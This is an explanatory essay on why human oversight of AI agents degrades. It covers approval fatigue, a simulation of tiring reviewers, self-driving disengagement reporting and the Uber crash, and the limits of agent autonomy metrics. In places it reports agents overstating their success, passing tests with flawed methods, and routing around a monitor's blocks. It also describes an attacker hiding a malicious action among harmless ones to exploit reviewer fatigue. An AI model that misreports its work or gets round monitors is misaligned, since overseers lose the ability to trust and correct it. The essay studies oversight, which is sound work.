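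The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and approval fatigue is another way this happens. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, people learn to stop paying attention to what they are approving. A good agent makes this worse in one respect, because "yes" is nearly always the right answer. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so a later model may learn from approvals that overseers gave without thinking.

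This position paper draws much of its evidence from aviation and from uses of AI other than agents, such as essay writing. Its evidence on AI agents is largely people's own accounts of supervising them, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The mechanisms are plausible, but it is still an open question how quickly a real overseer's catch rate declines over months of working with an agent.

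### How more approval requests could lower safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the consequences of approval fatigue. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and the other 83 dangerous enough to need a person's approval or be blocked outright. Software called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests.

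The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and then tires. At the ℓ-th review, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\cdot\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr)$$

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60% of those that come up at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

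A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't send it for review or because the reviewer approves it. Sending more actions for review reduces the first risk but increases the second. Suppose a dangerous action is 65th in the queue, where the reviewer has a 20% chance of stopping it. If the guard had let 32 harmless actions ahead of it through without review, the dangerous one would have been 33rd, and the chance would have been 84%.

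Turan tried every threshold for reviewers with different capacities. In each case, the safest setting sent the reviewer well under 100% of the actions:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
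| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the middle reviewer, seeing everything means that about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through instead of 35.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, if the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious one gets through 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends 26%, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has added about 100.

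No human reviewed these requests. Turan says that this is a modelling result and that the shape of the curve follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. If the reviewer never tired, the policy that minimised expected cost on these actions was to ask about almost everything. Turan also chose the speed of the decline and the floor of 20% rather than fitting them to data from people, and the formula does not account for breaks.

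Two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous, whereas a decent agent's requests are mostly harmless, so a real reviewer would use much more of their limited capacity reviewing safe ones. The low-prevalence effect, which the model leaves out, could then lower the catch rate further. There is good reason to look in real offices for the effect seen in the simulation, but the simulation's percentages don't show where a particular company should set its threshold.

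### When checking less is sensible

Checking less can still be right. Reviewing takes time that an overseer could spend on something else, and a company that always reviewed every action would gain little from having an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

Even in the flight experiments, whether people were complacent is open to dispute, because the charge assumes that we know how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an ideal monitoring pattern for a flight simulation with one automated task and compares it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time, which would be unexpected if complacency were the cause.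 This only partly supports checking less when automation is reliable, because the model's ideal pattern is the same at every level of reliability.

For the invoice agent, the basic calculation is short. Reviewing a payment is worth the cost if

$$q\,d\,L > k$$

where q is the chance that the payment contains a consequential error, d the chance that the reviewer would catch it, L the loss this would avoid, and k the cost of the review. Say that a review costs one dollar of the overseer's time, that he catches 80% of errors, and that a wrong payment loses 200 dollars on average. Reviewing then pays for itself only if more than one payment in 160, or about 0.6%, is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, he spends a dollar to save 16 cents.

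On these figures, the tired overseer may have been right to switch on auto-approve. By the rule of three, his 600 clean reviews put the upper limit on the agent's error rate at about 0.6%, which is just low enough to justify stopping, as long as neither the agent nor the invoices change. But his manager is thinking of raising the payment limit. If the average loss from a wrong payment rose to 4,000 dollars, reviewing would pay for itself even at one error in 3,200 payments. She would need about 12,000 clean reviews, rather than the 600 she has, to rule out a rate that high.

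The argument for checking less goes wrong when its only evidence comes from the checks being cut. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a week and 1% of them are wrong. An overseer who reviews them all finds about eight of the ten errors. When he gets busy and reviews only half, he finds about four. If he takes this for an improvement and cuts back to one payment in ten, he will find fewer than one error a week on average, and the agent will seem to have become excellent even though its error rate is still 1%.

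He could avoid the worst of this by dividing the errors he finds by the number of payments he reviewed, since four in 500 is the same rate as eight in 1,000. This works only if he picks the payments at random and still catches errors as well as he did before, and the experiments on rare targets give some reason to doubt the second condition. A small sample also leaves the error rate uncertain. If he reviews 20 payments a week for ten weeks and finds nothing wrong, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 1.9%, three times the rate at which reviewing pays for itself.

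He can cut back safely only if he learns the error rate from something other than his own reviews, since he will be doing fewer of them. A colleague could carry out a random audit, or the company could compare its payments with its suppliers' accounts. Turan points out that in work such as fraud detection, where the truth eventually becomes known, a company can measure both the person and the software against it and use whichever predicts better. The evidence also has to be recent, because a new version of the model or a new kind of invoice can suddenly change the error rate.

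## What did self-driving tests show about counting interventions?

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a person behind the wheel to take over when the software fails. A car can go a long way without a takeover because it drives well or because the person isn't watching. The invoice manager has the same problem. California required these companies to report takeovers for more than ten years, until the state's regulator dropped the measure in 2026.

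### What California counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called a reportable takeover a disengagement. Its old rule counted one when autonomous mode was turned off because a failure in the technology was detected or because the test driver needed to take immediate control for safety. Each company with a testing permit reported its disengagements and autonomous miles once a year. Companies drove more than 9 million miles under these permits in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Simulations and driving on private roads or in other states did not count. Driving under a deployment permit did not count either, so a company's most mature cars could drop out of the record.

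People ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, which is mean time between interventions with miles in place of hours. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported about 352,000 miles and 63 disengagements for 2017, or roughly 5,600 miles per disengagement.

The California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Routes alone can change a car's miles per disengagement severalfold. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles in cities. A company that does 90% of its testing on freeways would report about 5,300 miles, while one that does 90% in cities would report about 1,100 with the same car.

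Disengagement counts also depend on software policy. One company might program its cars to hand back control whenever the software has low confidence in its route through roadworks, while another has its cars continue slowly. The first company will record more disengagements, even though its cars may well be safer.

A company could also improve its published figure just by changing its instructions to test drivers. It can tell them to take over at the first doubt, or to wait and see whether the car handles the situation. Waiting shows the engineers more of what the software can do and lengthens the interval between interventions, but it puts anyone crossing the road in more danger.

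The definition was also open to interpretation. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the two cases in the rule itself. If one company counted precautionary takeovers and another did not, their reports would differ even if their cars and drivers had behaved identically.

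### What California asks for now

The California DMV updated its regulations on 28 April 2026, according to a background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing. The DMV says it removed disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had also lobbied for other measures and collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reports.

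The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires testing companies to report takeovers, stranded cars, mileage and hard braking. These reports become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of the update.

| What companies report | What counts | Does a test driver have to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after system failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Yes |
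| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to get it moving | No |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | No |
| Crashes | The full report that federal rules require | No |
| Police notices | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation by a car in autonomous mode | No |
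| Miles | Autonomous miles for each car, with and without a test driver | No |

Companies must also state when they have no system failures to report, so that an empty month can't be confused with a missing report. They can no longer leave out a failure just because a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

These rules are an improvement, mainly because most of the new measures don't depend on the test driver's attention. The takeover count still does, because a malfunction the driver fails to notice produces no report. The DMV leaves out routine takeovers, which removes many interventions unrelated to errors. But the company has to judge which takeovers followed a system failure, often without knowing what the car would have done if the driver had waited.

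The same regulations require test drivers to be aware of what the car is doing or to monitor it actively. They list the time, place and cause of each takeover among the contents of the monthly takeover report, but not whether the driver was paying attention in the hours without a takeover.

### Drivers who stopped watching

Google learned early that people would not keep watching the road in a car that drove itself. In 2012 it began lending employees outside the project cars that could drive themselves on freeways, and told them to watch the road the whole time. In its monthly project report for October 2015, the company described an employee who turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had also filmed people napping and putting on make-up. The company gave up on designs that relied on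 a person to take over and worked on cars that needed no driver. It found the problem by filming the drivers. A count of takeovers would have hidden it, because drivers who watched less would have taken over less often, making the cars look more reliable.

Uber's self-driving test cars still relied on human drivers when one of them killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

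The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data, its cameras and phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
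| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent, but its design left the emergency to the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

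The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking during autonomous driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, so the operator was the only remaining safeguard.

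Nothing in her employment record pointed to a problem. She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. No colleague had reported her, no supervisor had reprimanded her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Managers told investigators that they made random spot checks. Uber couldn't document how often, because it recorded a check only when it found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. It employed 254 operators in Tempe at the time of the crash, but without the number of checks, nobody can tell whether those 18 were nearly all the offenders or a small fraction of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at videos of the operator involved in the crash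 before it happened.

Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017, which let it run more cars. Before then, one person watched the road while a second noted unusual events on a laptop. Afterwards, a single operator with a tablet did both jobs. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that Uber's change increased the demands on the operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch.

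### Was it complacency?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing the 1993 flight-simulation experiments among other research. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it. The investigators explained that people generally become more complacent, and worse at detecting failures, as automation improves.

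That explanation only partly fits the Tempe crash. Citing company documents, *The New York Times* reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The test loop was 11.2 miles long, so even a car that met the target would have needed help nearly once a lap. Perhaps most of those interventions were for minor problems, and dangerous failures were rare enough for an operator to stop expecting them. The Tempe operator may also simply have broken a rule that nobody was enforcing. One crash can't show how much each contributed, but supervisors who had watched the footage could have caught her phone use in either case.

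The newspaper compared Uber's target with Waymo's 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The two companies drove different routes and may have counted differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to 1. Uber's cars probably were much worse. But a reader could not have learned from either number that an Uber operator was watching television, and her inattention would if anything have made Uber's figure look better. A log of her final trip would have shown 19 minutes of driving without an intervention until the last fiftieth of a second.

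When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The older cameras had recorded operators, but supervisors had rarely reviewed the footage. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who then reviewed the video. The NTSB said this began to address the failures in oversight.

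A camera of this kind gives direct evidence about one part of the catch rate, whether the person is looking at the road. It gives much less evidence about whether they would recognise a hazard and react in time, because someone can face the road while thinking about something else.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Perfectly attentive test drivers would still leave a problem of scale, because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could rule out a rate p as high as that, with 95% confidence, only after driving n miles without a death, where

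$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on the market.

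The California DMV requires far less driving. A company must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it can apply to test ordinary-sized cars without anyone in the driver's seat. Covering that distance without a death would only put an upper limit of about one death per 17,000 miles on the fatality rate, whereas human drivers have about one per 92 million. The DMV also asks for other evidence, including a structured argument for the system's safety, and it would be unreasonable to rely on mileage alone.

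The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same for twelve years, but its software changes much more often than that. If a test driver is on board, the record also depends partly on the driver. A fleet could complete 275 million miles without a death because its drivers prevented several, and that record would be little evidence of how the cars would do alone.

### Comparing crashes with human drivers

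Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can learn from them sooner. By the same formula, a fleet needs about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to rule out rates as high as the human ones that Kalra and Paddock used. If no one is in the driver's seat, a test driver also can't affect the results, although remote staff may still advise the car.

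In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. These figures are much better evidence of safety than a count of takeovers, because crashes happen whether or not an overseer is paying attention, and the human rate provides a baseline.

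The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason to want independent replication. Their result also depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads the cars used. Crash records are incomplete too, since people often don't report minor collisions. US officials estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and correcting for that raises the human rate by nearly half. A correction of that size can't explain the difference for pedestrians, because removing it would lower the 92% only to about 88%.

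The evidence is weaker for deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so having no deaths over that distance would be unsurprising even for human drivers.

### Where the comparison with software agents breaks down

An agent's intervention count has the same weaknesses as a disengagement count. Easy invoices lower it, as freeway miles do, and a setting that makes the agent ask before every unusual payment affects it in the same way as cautious driving software. The overseer's instructions matter just as much. A company that stores a complete record of its agent's actions but opens it only after a complaint is much like Uber with its unwatched footage.

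Car crashes are easier to detect than an AI agent's payment errors. A crash leaves damage within seconds, and often an injured person or a police report, and other people have every reason to tell the company about it. A payment to the wrong account leaves a record that looks almost exactly like that of a correct payment. The supplier may complain a month later or may not notice, and if the agent has overpaid, the supplier has some reason to keep quiet. A company that counted only the errors it learned about could therefore repeat the mistake of taking an unwatched agent for a reliable one, even after it had stopped relying on intervention counts.

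The manager may also have no human error rate to compare the agent with. States have counted crashes by human drivers for decades, but few companies know how often their own clerks pay the wrong account. She would have to measure that before she could say whether the agent makes fewer mistakes.

An accountant can compare last month's payments with the original invoices and find errors that everyone missed at the time. That is one advantage she has over Uber, which could not give its operator another chance to look up before the crash on Mill Avenue.

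## Which AI agent metrics fail to separate the two cases?

The manager at the invoice company could ask for at least seven metrics on how independently her agent works, but she couldn't tell from any one of them whether the agent is reliable or unwatched. The table compares an agent that makes few errors under an attentive overseer with one that makes many errors nobody catches.

| Metric | Reliable agent | Unwatched agent | What else changes it |
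|---|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Long, because nobody needs to stop it | Long, because nobody does stop it | Speed of the model, size of the task |
| Auto-approve share | High, because the overseer has good reason to trust it | High, because the overseer is tired of prompts | The product's default setting |
| Approval rate | Near 100%, because nearly all requests are fine | Near 100%, because the overseer agrees to everything | Which actions need permission |
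| Interruptions per turn | Low | Low | Slow software, harder tasks, changes of mind |
| Interventions per session | Low | Low | Length of the session |
| Share of tasks finished without a person | High | High | Who decides that a task is finished |
| Share of work escalated | Low, if the agent is rarely unsure | Low, if the agent is overconfident | The rule for escalating |

A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the point where the agent stops. Escalating work means passing it to a person for a decision.

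### How long an agent works before it stops

Several of these figures appear in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

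Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers that better models can't be the whole explanation. It suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. The inference is reasonable, but the rise would also be smooth if people were slowly getting used to leaving the agent alone without checking whether it deserved their trust.

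Turn duration also depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on generating output, fast mode would shorten it to 18 minutes without changing the errors in it.

The mix of users also affects the 99.9th percentile of turn length. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic gives as a possible reason for the decline. Suppose one turn in 500 lasts over an hour, and newcomers then double the number of turns, with none of theirs lasting that long. Now only one turn in 1,000 lasts over an hour, so the 99.9th percentile drops to an hour, although the original users' behavior hasn't changed.

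Later data from outside Anthropic look similar. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These are different users from Anthropic's, and probably earlier adopters than most, so the increase from 45 to 55 minutes is not good evidence of a trend.

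### Auto-approve and permission prompts

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may just be changing a default that never suited them.

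The users at the far end of that curve are unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have differed from everyone else from the start. Users who were disappointed with the agent may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had grown.

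The approval rate is the share of permission requests that people grant. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users grant 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic uses this figure, along with the risk of approval fatigue, to argue for automating most approvals.

The 93% approval rate supports the claim that prompts rarely change what the agent does, but it can't show whether they should have changed it more often. Approving 93% of 1,000 requests means refusing 70. Those 70 could be all the bad requests the agent made, or they could be one in five of 350 bad requests, with the other 280 approved.

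An average approval rate can also mask large differences between users. Suppose half of the users approve every prompt, the other half approve 86%, and both halves see equally many prompts. The average is 93%. If everyone in the first half switches on auto-approve, they no longer see prompts, and the average falls to 86%. Users would seem to have become stricter, when users as a group now review only half as many requests.

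A product's design determines which actions can reach a person. In the auto mode that Anthropic describes, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking anyone, and an automated monitor checks most other actions. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. A person hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The log of a session could therefore show no human contact even if the monitor blocked 19 actions, as long as no three blocks were in a row.

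People who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it.

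Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relies on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, so the 61% is a rough guide at best. It is still a good reason not to count an approval as a review. The time someone took to answer the prompt would be a better sign of whether they reviewed the action.

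### Do more interruptions mean closer monitoring?

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic argues that experienced users have switched from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that the rise in interruptions alongside auto-approve "indicates some form of active monitoring".

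This argument has some merit, because someone has to be present to interrupt an agent but not to auto-approve its actions. If experienced users as a group had stopped watching, their interruptions should have become rarer. But the conclusion reveals little about how much of the agent's work anyone checks, and the figures have several other explanations.

The average auto-approve rate and the average interrupt rate may reflect the behavior of different people. Suppose there are 100 experienced users with equally many turns. Forty always use auto-approve and never look at the agent, while the other 60 never use auto-approve and interrupt the agent in 15% of turns. The group then has a 40% auto-approve rate and a 9% interrupt rate, as in Anthropic's data, but nobody in it monitors an auto-approved agent. The interrupt rate within auto-approved sessions would be much more informative than the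 two averages.

Interruptions may also replace refusals. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone using auto-approve has to interrupt it. Suppose a newcomer stops the agent 12 times in 100 turns, seven times by refusing a request and five times by interrupting. After switching to auto-approve, they stop it nine times in 100 turns, always by interrupting. Their interrupt rate has nearly doubled, even though they stop the agent a quarter less often.

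Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting may explain some of the shift, and that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also found more interruptions on more complex tasks. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could therefore come from harder tasks, even if people watch no more closely than before.

The reasons for interrupting weaken the inference further. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause:

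| Why people interrupted Claude Code | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The remaining 32% of interruptions had reasons not on the list. Only the top category, context and corrections, clearly involves a user following the substance of the work, and even then the user may be supplying a fact they forgot to mention rather than correcting an error by the agent. A user can notice that an agent is hanging without reading its code. If context and corrections made up 32% of interruptions for both newcomers and experienced users, they would account for interruptions in 1.6% of turns for newcomers and 2.9% for experienced users. But the reasons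 may differ between the two groups, in which case impatience could explain much of the rise.

In the SWE-chat data, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. Far more often, they let it finish and then objected. Baumann and colleagues call this pushback, which includes corrections, rejections and reports of failure. It followed about 46% of prompts. A metric that counts only interruptions would miss most of the times people disagreed with the agent.

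Those objections hardly varied with how much of the code the agent had written, but the rate of apparent security flaws did. Baumann and colleagues scanned the finished code for vulnerabilities. Where people and agents had written it together, the scanner flagged 0.15 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. Where the agent had written more than 99% of it, which they call vibe coding, the rate was about three times as high, at 0.47. Interruptions stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns whichever way people worked, and pushback stayed at roughly 46%.

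People also kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, 65% compared with 56%. Baumann and colleagues say this may reflect better output or less scrutiny. The flagged vulnerabilities make less scrutiny the more likely explanation, but they don't prove it. Scanner warnings include false alarms, the two kinds of session may involve different tasks, and the interruption data cover only Claude Code, while the scan also covers other agents.

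### Overseers who wait on purpose

An overseer may also intervene late because they are good at the job. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, and each could intervene once per tunnel. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the people, not the robot.

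The experts gave the robot more time than the novices did. They and the intermediate operators stepped in closer to the point where it really was stuck, and after their help the robot explored significantly more ground than it did alone or with help from novices. The novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, yet they were about as confident in their interventions as the experienced operators. In one tunnel, the robot did better with no human help.

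Measured by time to first intervention, this robot would look more reliable under the experienced operators, although its behaviour was identical. They waited longer because they had better judgement, but someone who had fallen asleep would have taken even longer to intervene. Only five participants were experienced, and because operators could intervene only once per tunnel, the study can't show how often they would step in over a whole shift. It does show why oversight doesn't always improve when interruptions increase or worsen when they decrease.

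### Fewer interventions and more success

Anthropic also found that between August and December 2025, its employees' interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This is stronger evidence than any of the figures above because an overseer who stops paying attention will intervene less, but that alone does not help the agent complete difficult work.

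Its weakness is that Claude judged which tasks had succeeded by analysing the sessions. If users catch fewer errors, they complain less, and a judge that relies on their complaints will count more successes. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 70 of 100 hard tasks. At first, users object to all 70, and the judge counts 30 successes. Later, the agent still makes 70 errors, but users notice only 40 and the judge overlooks the other 30, so it counts 60 successes. Counted successes have doubled and interventions have fallen by 43%, close to the 39% in Anthropic's data, even though the agent has not improved.

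That is an extreme case. A judge that reads the whole session should find some errors without a user's help, and at least some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell from the data how much. A doubling could also mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and those would justify very different amounts of supervision. The success rate covers only the hardest of four classes of task, while the number of interventions is an average per session, so the two trends may partly describe different work.

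A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and uses a stricter test of success. It counts a session as a verified success only if Claude judged the session successful and found at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

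Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Apparent novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Each prompt led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in a typical expert session. The gap in success remained when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, similar value and the same month. Longer runs between prompts were therefore associated with better results, which is hard to explain if people leave agents alone mainly out of neglect.

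However, Claude judged users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and by who corrected whom, so some users were rated experts because they checked the agent's work. It is therefore hard to tell whether the long runs were safe because the agent was reliable or because these users supervised it well.

The signs of success are also incomplete. A user who missed an error can sincerely confirm that everything works, and an agent can pass a test with a flawed method, as the one in the fruit-fly laboratory did. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the code after the session. It also excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity and where one would most expect to find unwatched agents.

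### Work finished without a person, and work passed to one

The share of tasks finished without a person depends on who decides that a task is finished. If the invoice agent marks its own payments as complete, it scores 100% for its nine days without a correction, because payments to the wrong accounts also count as complete. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

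Human involvement can fall as tasks get harder. Among agents that customers had built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give their agents more freedom. A company whose agents moved on to harder work might therefore report less human involvement even if the agents had not improved.

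Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may check the results later without Anthropic seeing the check. The 33% of actions without a visible person could therefore include both carefully audited work and work that nobody looks at.

A low share of escalated work looks like a sign of competence, but it depends on the rule for escalating. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. A rule then accepted answers above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a human reviewer. If s is the share of answers the rule accepts, a the accuracy of those answers and h the accuracy of the reviewed ones,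 the overall accuracy is

$$R = s\,a + (1-s)\,h$$

For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to find the rule that required the least review while meeting a 76% overall accuracy target with some margin. They then tested the rule on the other half. Of the two almost equally accurate systems mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply, so more of its answers could safely be accepted without review.

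GLM-5.2 had the least review of the 16 systems but was not the safest. It escalated only 10.9% of cases, so a dashboard would have shown it as the most independent. Judging from the reported figures, though, about a quarter of the answers it passed without review were wrong, and the evidence was too weak to show that it met the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to escalate every case, even though its own accuracy was only about two percentage points below Sonnet 5's, because it used only five confidence levels and none gave a workable cut-off.

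The target matters even more. When Chatrath and colleagues raised it from 76% to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a reviewer, even though the agents and their answers had not changed.

The share of work that an agent passes to people doesn't measure whether those people improve it. No human reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and the results depend on that assumption. If reviewers simply approved every answer they received, Sonnet 5's escalated share would still be 29.6%, but its overall accuracy would fall to roughly the 72.5% it achieves alone.

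### Scores from tests

Tests with known answers can be run without an overseer. Researchers let an agent work through a set of tasks without help and compare its results with the correct ones, so nobody's attention affects the score. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* does this for 15 agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which contains open-ended problems that often require browsing the web.

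The tracker uses twelve measures, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* groups under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Over two years of model development, accuracy has risen steadily, but the overall reliability score has risen only a little. The safety results are directly relevant to the manager's decision because incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

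She should read the word "reliability" with care, though. One of the measures asks whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score is

$$\text{consistency} = (2p-1)^2$$

On a measure of consistency, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, the same as one that fails nine times in ten. An agent that always fails, for example by paying the wrong account every time, gets a perfect score of 1. That is sensible for such a measure, but a manager also needs the agent to be correct. The scoring helps explain how an agent with 27.6% accuracy can have the same overall reliability score, 0.76, as one with 46.7%.

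METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the agent completes half of the time. Anthropic cites an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes in Claude Code, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a person, while turn duration measures how long the agent runs. METR's test also involves no human interaction and no real consequences.

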